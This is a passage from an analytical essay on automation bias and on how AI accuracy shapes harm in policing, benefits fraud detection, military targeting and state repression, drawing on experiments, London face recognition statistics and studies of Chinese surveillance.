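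Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that professional pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who testifies that he checked a match may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

The more accurate a system is, the less reason people have to check it. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how this can make decisions worse. In a simplified version, checking always finds the right answer but takes effort, so a worker checks only if the machine has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the machine is right 75% of the time, the worker checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, the worker checks nothing and gets 15% of cases wrong.

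Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, and knew how accurate it was.

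Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% accurate AI and spent less time on each application. Their decisions were slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that factored in their confidence. After exclusions, the two groups had only 81 recruiters in total.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same results differently. By his calculation, recruiters made the right choice about 74% of the time with the better AI, 75% with the worse one and 72% with none. If those with the better AI had always followed it, they would have been right about 85% of the time. They must have overruled it on at least a tenth of the applications, usually when it was correct.

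The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people make less effort when they have a better AI, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions. It also shows that making less effort is different from obeying. Collins's advice to leave simple predictions to the machine makes sense if the machine is 85% accurate. But only 15% of the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone were right, so the state needed people who would overrule it.

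### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

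In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology, and that people learn its limits as they learn more. But these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

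Relying on advice was also reasonable for many of these participants. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Those who did better in practice were less likely to change their answers later.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, civilians switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper also reports lower figures of 9.0% and 3.9%, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

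Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but their study cannot establish this. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and had more experience with AI. Fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians, although the researchers still found the difference after adjusting for this.

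How the researchers described an adviser's testing strongly affected the cadets but barely affected the civilians. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% of the time when it was said to be still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, and testing should count for something, but the advice in the experiment was just as likely to be wrong under either description. An officer who trusts systems according to how much testing they have had can be misled by whoever describes that testing.

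### Face matches and prior suspicions

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to act as police face examiners. Participants compared a real surveillance picture of a suspect with photographs of three lookalikes, presented as results of a face recognition search. The researchers randomly assigned each lookalike a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average, the next 3.58 and the lowest 3.20.

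The scores changed how similar the faces seemed to participants, but not whom they chose; they picked the three faces about equally often. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants picked somebody, although none of the three was the culprit and they could have answered "none of them". Police make the same error when the culprit is not in the database.

In a second task, random biographical details replaced the scores. Participants most often chose the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Many real systems show examiners this kind of information beside each photograph. The participants were not very attentive (only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check), so a careful examiner might do better.

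But even trained professionals can be misled by a system's output. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list, and more often declared it a match. In another experiment, wrong advice from an AI made both professional face matchers and novices less accurate.

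The way a system presents its answer also affects people's judgements. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the output of a face recognition system that made no mistakes on the test photographs. Some saw a similarity score and others only the system's decision. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision were more inclined to say "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant equalled the system's accuracy, so even those who saw only its decision sometimes wrongly overruled it.

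Police officers in the Netherlands were also selective about when to follow a machine. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which they used a realistic mock system for predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This independence could help correct the system's mistakes. But when a recommendation matches an officer's mistaken suspicion, it only makes the officer more certain.

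Other Dutch experiments found a similar pattern involving ethnicity. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination.

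### What decides between distrust and overtrust?

*Algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than overtrust. This figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was right from the start, and had no reason to switch,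 would then count as having rejected good advice.

The recruiters and the face-matching study are better evidence of distrust, because in both cases people did worse than the system they were using. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier research in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, note that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. In one experiment the paper cites, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate.

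Horowitz and Kahn note that people seem to trust a machine less after they have seen it fail, even if it is usually reliable. People also rely on it less when they are good at the task themselves, and more when the task is hard, when someone they trust has vouched for it, or when its output matches what they already suspected. Long runs of correct answers also cause overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

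Coercive settings combine several conditions that favour overtrust. A fraud investigator or a detective already expects to find wrongdoing, so a flag usually matches that expectation. Staff often cannot judge the case well without the system, and they rarely see it fail. The same people might be sceptical of software that recommended releasing a suspect or dropping a debt. If so, human judgement would overturn some correct clearances and leave many false accusations in place.

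Scepticism may not protect the accused, either. Privacy SOS, a campaign website on surveillance, describes a face recognition study in which a "match" label biased people's decisions even when they distrusted its source.

### Why following the machine is safer for the official

An official can have good reason to act on a flag that is probably wrong if the opposite mistake would be punished more heavily. Suppose only 30% of a system's flags are correct, and an official's career suffers ten times as much from clearing a guilty person as from acting against an innocent one. If acting against an innocent person carries a penalty of 1 unit, the average penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for clearing a flagged person and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units for acting on the flag, so the official does better by acting. With these penalties, ignoring a flag would be safer for the official only if fewer than one flag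 in 11 were correct.

The penalties are invented, but such a gap is plausible. If a judge releases someone against a computer's advice and that person commits a murder, the advice is on file and the victim's family will hear about it. If the judge keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can show that the person would have behaved well. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. This might make officials reluctant to arrest anyone, but a machine's recommendation can reverse the effect, because accepting it feels like doing nothing and overruling it becomes the action an official has to justify.

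Telling people they are responsible may not help much. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

Officials can also escape consequences after an error is discovered. R Street, a US think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants spotted made-up quotations and other AI errors in them. Lawyers who submit filings with such errors can face sanctions, but judges face few formal consequences.

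Public opinion may put little pressure on agencies to check AI outputs properly. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human judge's. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, closed this gap, though only partly among Black liberals. A court could therefore gain most of the public approval that comes with human judgement by adding only a minimal review.

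#### Orders, targets and time

Sometimes the institution decides to trust the machine, and the operator only carries out that decision. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Michigan's benefits staff likewise had to apply the same rules as the software, so a sceptical employee had little room to disagree.

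Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Israel's Lavender system. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to review each target were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, training individual officers to be more sceptical would have done little good, because the officers were applying their commanders' rule. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described both hurried checks and permissive rules, which could easily have existed together.

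Pressure to meet output goals has a similar effect. The Dutch government expected its agencies to recover wrongly paid benefits, and American commanders rushed to supply targets for the first day of the Iran war. Even without individual quotas, when managers count debts raised or targets approved, a rejected flag looks like unfinished work, and checking one thoroughly leaves less time for the next.

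Time pressure also makes people more inclined to accept the machine's answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft. The effect is modest, and time may not explain all of it. But participants made only ten decisions, while an analyst with a hundred targets to review before morning may have to choose which ones to check.

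#### Accuracy claims and missing feedback

An official who cannot test a system depends on what its seller or managers say about it. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" shows how much a general assurance can matter. Collins notes that the recruiters were also told that the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well". They may therefore have reacted to the praise rather than the percentage. Similarly, a vendor's accuracy figure for good photographs can mislead a detective who is working from a poor one.

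Officials often don't get the feedback that would correct such claims. Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned after each of the first 12 applications whether they had been right. A caseworker who raises a false debt may never find out it was false, because the person pays, gives up or never receives the letter. If half of a system's flags were wrong but only one false flag in 50 came to light, staff would know of one error in every 100 flags and could honestly believe that the system was 99% accurate.

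The people the system wrongly accused are best placed to correct this belief, but they seldom have the means. They may be in jail, unable to afford a lawyer, unaware that software was involved or, after a strike, dead. In Michigan, even failing to respond counted as fraud, so cases against the people least able to defend themselves made the system look more successful.

### How far do the experiments carry over to an arrest or a strike?

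Most of these experiments used people who do not make such decisions for a living. Daish and colleagues, for example, tested parole decisions on 48 non-experts in 2026. The studies of pilots, fingerprint examiners and police officers show that professionals also make these errors, but the results for cadets suggest training might reduce them. The civilians' 18% error rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for army officers, nor is either group's rate for a police force.

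The laboratory experiments also remove many of the pressures of the job. Participants made a very simple choice between two kinds of aircraft, and rejecting advice did not put a promotion or anyone's life at risk. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, so higher stakes could make officials more careful. But higher stakes could also make an official more afraid of overruling a flag that turns out to be right. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger in a real agency.

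Researchers ran an experiment with real judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test how scores predicting a defendant's risk affect pretrial decisions. Even this kind of experiment has limits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that judges' responses to such scores depend partly on the experiment's design. For instance, a judge who sees scores in only some cases might treat them differently from one who sees them every day.

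The aircraft experiments resemble a strike more closely than an arrest. In both the experiments and a strike, the operator must quickly judge an identification and may have little other information. But the participants worked alone, while several people usually handle a target before anyone fires. They might catch each other's errors, or each might assume that someone else had already checked. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams in future experiments, which would help show which happens more often.

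In the known wrongful arrests, police often had weeks or months to reconsider, so hasty trust in a machine is a poor explanation. The experiments on prior suspicion seem more relevant. Detectives favoured evidence that fitted their suspect long before face recognition existed, and they can do the same after an informant's tip. The software adds a steady supply of plausible suspects whom police would otherwise have had no reason to investigate.

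## When does a less accurate system do more harm than a more accurate one?

An agency that buys a more accurate system may trust it more and use it on more people. Either change can cause more harm than the lower error rate prevents. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large these effects would have to be.

wrongful actions = people screened × share who are innocent × false positive rate × chance that officials act on a flag

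Suppose a police force screens 1,000,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, using a system with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The system flags about 1,000 innocent people, and if officers arrest half of them, there are about 500 wrongful arrests. A more accurate system with a lower false positive rate leads to more wrongful arrests only if the force also screens enough additional people, or arrests a large enough share of those flagged, to outweigh the improvement.

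The formula counts every wrongful action equally, whether it is a night in a cell or a missile strike. It also leaves out people the system flags correctly, an omission that matters a great deal when the government's aim is abusive.

### How trust changes the number of errors

Let *q* be the system's accuracy, and assume that it wrongly flags a share 1 − *q* of innocent people. Suppose the chance that officials act on a flag is *q*^*k*, where *k* measures how strongly they respond to accuracy. Wrongful actions are then proportional to *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*). With *k* = 4, the results are:

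| Accuracy (*q*) | Innocent people flagged, per 1,000 | Chance that officials act | Wrongful actions, per 1,000 innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 6% | 31 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 41% | 82 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 66% | 66 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 96% | 10 |

The system that is right 80% of the time does the most harm. Officials mostly ignore the one that is no better than a coin toss, and the one that is right 99% of the time makes few mistakes for them to act on. In general, harm peaks at an accuracy of *k*/(*k* + 1), where a small improvement raises the chance of action by the same proportion as it lowers the number of false flags. An agency that replaced the coin-toss system would harm fewer innocent people only if the new system were right more than 96% of the time.

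Nobody has measured *k* for a police force or a welfare agency, and the result depends heavily on it. If *k* is 1, harm peaks at 50% accuracy, and any improvement beyond that reduces it. If officials act on every flag regardless of accuracy, *k* is zero and a more accurate system always does less harm. Michigan came close to this when its computer made fraud findings that nobody checked.

The effect of trust is also limited because officials cannot act on more than 100% of flags. If a new system halves the number of false flags, wrongful actions will rise only if officials more than double the share of flags they act on. An agency that already acts on 60% of its flags cannot do that. Greater trust is therefore most dangerous where staff ignored most of a system's flags before they began to believe them.

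The evidence for the model is mixed. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when they had a better AI and made no better decisions, which fits the model loosely. London's police don't fit it. Their live face recognition was very precise in 2024–25, yet they arrested none of the people it wrongly flagged. An officer who has stopped someone in the street can ask who they are, and this quick check can keep the chance of a wrongful arrest low even when officers place a lot of trust in the system.

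Inflated accuracy claims make the problem worse. If a system is right 80% of the time but staff believe it is right 95% of the time, the model gives 163 wrongful actions per 1,000 innocent people, about twice as many as when staff know the true accuracy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that people widely misjudge the accuracy of systems that predict behaviour, and that published figures can create unfounded trust.

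A medical case shows how far a tool's measured accuracy can fall below its developer's claims. In 2017 the healthcare software company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance at separating patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not, and 1 is perfect separation. After hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the tool, an outside study measured 0.63. According to an essay on AI as a "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input made the tool look accurate in testing but was no use for early warning.

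Face recognition scores can mislead in a different way. Gerchick and Cagle of the ACLU point out that one US government test counts a search as successful if the right person appears anywhere in the list of results. A product could score 98% on this test while listing the right person among dozens of lookalikes, leaving a detective to pick him out. Companies use these scores to sell to police, and some lawmakers have proposed letting police use any system that scores high enough.

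### Did police use face recognition more as it improved?

A more accurate system can make more errors in total if it is used more widely, even if officials trust it no more than before. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people with a false positive rate of 1% and wrongly flags about 1,000. If it then buys a system with a rate of 0.1% and screens 2,000,000 people, it wrongly flags about 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this could happen with face recognition.

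The new system may still be worthwhile despite producing more false flags in total. Each scan is a tenth as likely to produce a false flag, and the agency may also find twenty times as many of the people it is looking for. But twice as many innocent people need someone to correct a mistake. If the agency scans the same people twenty times as often, each of them also faces twice the risk of a false flag over a year.

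London's use of facial recognition provides a real comparison. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* covers two deployments in February 2020, when the Metropolitan Police had just begun using the technology regularly. The later figures come from the police.

| | Two deployments, February 2020 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 13,200 | More than 3 million |
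| False alerts | 7 | 10 |
| False alerts per face scanned | About 1 in 1,900 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Innocent people whom officers questioned or spoke to | 5 | 6 |
| Arrests | 1 | 962 |

The false alert rate fell about 160-fold and the number of scans rose about 230-fold, so the number of false alerts changed little. But the first column covers two days and the second a whole year. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in surveillance keeps growing but so do doubts* provides a fairer starting point. It reports that the force scanned about 125,000 faces between February 2020 and July 2022, or roughly 50,000 a year. At the early error rate, that many scans would have produced about 27 false alerts a year, more than the ten in 2024–25. The early rate is uncertain, though, because all seven false alerts came from a single deployment. On these figures, London's police have greatly expanded their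 scanning without a clear increase in the number of people wrongly flagged.

Those errors may not be spread evenly across racial groups. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. A real bias would be hard to detect from so few errors, though more scans would eventually make it clearer.

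Longer watchlists are another form of wider use, and they also produce more false matches. Earlier versions of the Metropolitan Police's software wrongly matched about one person in 1,000 against lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. A 2023 test of a newer version found one false match in 6,000 people with a list of 10,000. Adjusted for list size, the newer software was about 15 to 30 times better, but the longer list cancelled most of that gain.

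Police elsewhere in Britain have expanded their use of face recognition too. A consultancy counted 13.3 million faces scanned in England and Wales since 2015, 77% of them in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). In London, the force plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, SC Media reports. In November 2026 it also began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld face recognition devices, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

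Better accuracy probably contributed to this growth. When the Metropolitan Police announced in 2025 that it would scale up its use of live facial recognition, it cited the very low false alert rate. The programme's director said that the early algorithms "maybe weren't as good", and that the tool had become precise as the software improved and officers got better at using it (Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*). But the force also cited hundreds of arrests and public support, and it later won a court case over the technology. No similar force kept a poor system over the same years, so it is impossible to say how much the Met's use would have grown without better accuracy.

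A more accurate system may also spread to uses where a mistake does more harm. The Federation of American Scientists notes that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement now uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status, where a false match could lead to the detention or deportation of a US citizen. If deporting the wrong person does a hundred times as much harm as stopping the wrong person for a five-minute conversation in the street, a system used for deportations would do ten times as much harm per person screened as one used for street stops, even with a tenth of the error rate, provided officials acted on both systems' flags equally often.

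### When the flags are correct but the purpose is abusive

So far, accuracy has done harm only by affecting how much people trust and use a system. If a government wants to jail its critics, each correct flag also does harm. Suppose the government uses either a crude system or a precise one to screen 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of whom are dissidents, and seizes everyone the system flags.

| | Crude system | Precise system |
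|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Dissidents seized | 200 | 950 |
| Bystanders seized | About 5,000 | About 100 |

The precise system seizes about 4,900 fewer bystanders but 750 more dissidents. It does more harm only if seizing a dissident is more than about 6.5 times as bad as seizing a bystander (4,900 ÷ 750).

Someone could reasonably put the figure higher or lower. A dissident may get ten years in prison while the police release a bystander after a week. Jailing an organiser may end a movement that many others depend on. But a government that does not admit mistakes may treat the bystander just as badly, and random arrests can frighten people who have never criticised anyone.

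The break-even figure also depends on how the crude system fails. If its false positive rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, it would seize about 500 bystanders, and the precise system would spare only 400 of them. The precise system would then be worse even if harm to a dissident counted only slightly more than half as much as harm to a bystander. A crude system whose errors are mostly misses gives dissidents some protection while doing little harm to everyone else.

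The break-even figure also depends on the number of dissidents. With 100 dissidents, the precise system would catch 75 more of them and still spare about 4,900 bystanders, so the figure would rise to about 65. With 10,000, it would fall to about 0.65. Accuracy helps bystanders most when the state is hunting for very few people, and it does more damage as more of the population opposes the state.

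Wider use makes the precise system look worse. If the government were pleased enough with it to screen ten times as many people, with the same share of dissidents, it would seize 9,500 dissidents and about 1,000 bystanders. That is still 4,000 fewer bystanders than the crude system seized in the smaller population, but 9,300 more dissidents. The break-even figure drops from 6.5 to about 0.4. Studies of repression examine the separate question of whether governments actually seize fewer bystanders when their information improves.

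Governments can use such a system for more than making arrests. Gerchick and Cagle argue that even perfectly accurate face recognition would be dangerous because governments could follow people to a protest or a doctor's appointment. The table leaves out this harm, which falls on everyone the cameras can recognise.

### Do agencies replace old systems when better ones exist?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that agencies often don't adopt the best available technology quickly, so middling systems might do harm for a long time. It draws on an inventory of about 50 systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, including the risk of crime and of child abuse. Most use decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and the inventory includes no transformers, the type of model behind today's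 chatbots.

The essay attributes much of this delay to safety, because a complex model's failures are harder to foresee. On that view, slow replacement protects people, as it would have if hospitals had waited before using Epic's sepsis tool. Other delays, such as the delay in replacing the US military's target database, have no such benefit.

Older methods are not always less accurate. According to Wang and colleagues, the credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could understand them. Replacing an old risk score with a modern model may therefore improve accuracy very little, whereas replacing an old face matcher can reduce false matches many times over.

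The essay also predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. That has not held for chatbots, which West Midlands Police were using, apparently without authorisation, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Agencies may take years to replace an official database, while their staff start using a new tool within days. Staff can then use the new tool with the old records, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

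### Why some predictions stay unreliable

Face search software is used to check whether two pictures show the same person, which is already either true or false. With a clear enough picture, better software can be right almost every time. A court that asks whether a defendant will commit another crime is asking about something that has not happened yet.

Wang and colleagues studied *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and closely examined eight systems, including COMPAS, which US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers argue that such predictions have limits that better software cannot remove. Agencies see only part of a person's life, and some crimes are impulsive, so even the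 people who commit them may not know beforehand that they will.

Their main evidence on COMPAS comes from Dressel and Farid, who found that it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. If the extra inputs had contained much useful information about future crime, COMPAS should have been clearly more accurate. This is good evidence that COMPAS was a poor product, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit on predicting crime, since a stronger model with richer records might do better. But collecting those records could mean closer surveillance of people's lives, which would add to the power of an abusive state.

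In the trust model, such a limit could keep a system close to its most harmful point. With *k* = 4, raising accuracy from 65% to 70% increases wrongful actions by about 15%. A face matcher can improve beyond this range, but a crime prediction system may stay in it for as long as courts use it.

A prediction tool can perform worse in a new place. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the original data, so courts detain too many people. If a certain score meant a 20% risk of violence in the original data, it might mean only about 2% where violence is a tenth as common, and a judge could not tell the difference from the score alone.

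Prediction errors also tend to fall more heavily on groups with higher recorded arrest rates. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a sensitivity of 50% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, police will arrest 200 people again. The tool flags 100 of them and about 67 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 8%. In the second group, police will arrest 400 people again. The tool flags 200 of them and about 133 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 22%. A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, but someone who won't be arrested again is almost three times as likely to be flagged in the second. A perfect tool would have no such gap, but the limits on prediction rule one out. The higher arrest rate may itself reflect heavier policing, and COMPAS was built to predict arrests and missed court dates, not crimes.

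Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. They conclude that people should regard systems that base decisions on such predictions as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues dispute this, saying they found no such decision among the systems they examined. Detaining a defendant, for instance, can put him out of work and change what he does after his release.

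### Are the people it replaces any better?

A system that makes many mistakes may still be an improvement if officials were making more. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. Professional face examiners are wrong about 30% of the time on simulated searches. The Federation of American Scientists cites evidence that current software recognises faces better than the typical person. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters chose correctly about 72% of the time without AI, while the better of the two imperfect AIs was right about 85% of the time.

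In other cases, people were at least as accurate as the software. COMPAS was only as accurate as untrained members of the public. Michigan reversed fraud findings made by the computer alone about twice as often as those an investigator had also handled, so replacing the investigators with the computer would hardly have helped.

The comparison with human error is fair only if the system takes over decisions that officials would have made anyway. Suppose staff accuse 1,000 people a year and 30% of the accusations are false. A system that is wrong half as often would reduce false accusations from 300 to 150. But if it is so cheap to run that the agency accuses 5,000 people, 750 of them will be innocent. Above 2,000 accusations a year, the agency would falsely accuse more people than its staff did without the system.

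Live face recognition in London mostly gives police extra decisions to make. No officer could compare every passer-by with thousands of photographs, so almost all of the false alerts, and many of the arrests, would not have happened without it. A handheld scanner, by contrast, might prevent a wrongful detention if it confirmed the identity of someone whom an officer would otherwise have taken to a police station.

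People's mistakes can also be easier to catch because different people make different ones. If two officials are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same case only 9% of the time. If a program gets a file wrong, running it again usually gives the same wrong answer. Two officials lose much of their advantage over the program when they both start from the same false match.

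## Is accurate or inaccurate AI worse in the hands of a repressive state?

Accurate AI is most harmful when a repressive state is looking for particular opponents, but a state that wants to subdue a whole population can do great harm with a system that barely works.

### The case against accurate face recognition

Law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger want a ban on face recognition, and better software makes them more worried. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial Recognition Technology* quotes Hartzog as saying the technology is "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

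Hartzog thinks faces are unlike other identifiers. They are hard to hide, and a camera can capture them from far away, which a fingerprint reader cannot do. According to Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, governments already hold named photographs of law-abiding people, such as driving licence records. A state may therefore be able to identify everyone at a protest without asking anyone to register. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) says the United States had never before had such a powerful way to track its citizens.

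Hartzog and Selinger also worry about how a state acquires the power of face recognition. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they allude to the Trojan horse, because people welcome the technology for its promise to find missing people or sort their holiday pictures. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* argues that such uses make face recognition seem normal, and that US law makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable as a result. Accuracy probably speeds this up, since few people would welcome a phone that often failed to recognise its owner.

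Hartzog and Selinger are mostly describing what governments could do. Studies of China show what one government has done.

### Police purchases and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) linked records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 to a database of nearly three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from face recognition companies.

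Police buy more face recognition software after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. Then they checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more of the software.

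An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of AI software cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring four extra incidents, it would bring about three in a place with that much more police software. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

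The study measured purchases, not accuracy. But cameras alone did not reduce protest, even though people can see a camera whether or not software analyses the footage, which suggests that identifying people is what reduced it. The estimate for software alone is imprecise, and police forces that bought a lot of it may have differed from others in ways the study did not account for. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

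The purchases also helped the technology advance. After a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 49%. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's spending on repression can help fund products that other governments buy.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains why better information can also lead a government to arrest more people. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep many people content, for example by spending on welfare, so that they do not join a protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can jail them instead, which is cheaper.

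Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme. By 2005 about 40 prefectures had finished its first phase, which combined population databases, identity checks in places such as hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted local police, who could stop the journey. Counties in these prefectures then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere, so people the police never noticed also missed out on some public spending.

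The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties had by 2012. Recorded political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, and Xu describes this as almost a doubling. The increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and others had closed, perhaps because police had already arrested most dissidents or people had learned to hide.

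Much of this happened before modern face recognition, and the detention records come from human rights groups and are incomplete. Xu's results are good evidence that a repressive state uses better information to repress more, but they do not isolate the effect of more accurate software.

The information need not come from AI. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program. Research that Xu cites found that the earnings of people on the list fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Correcting errors in the list would only have made the punishment more precise.

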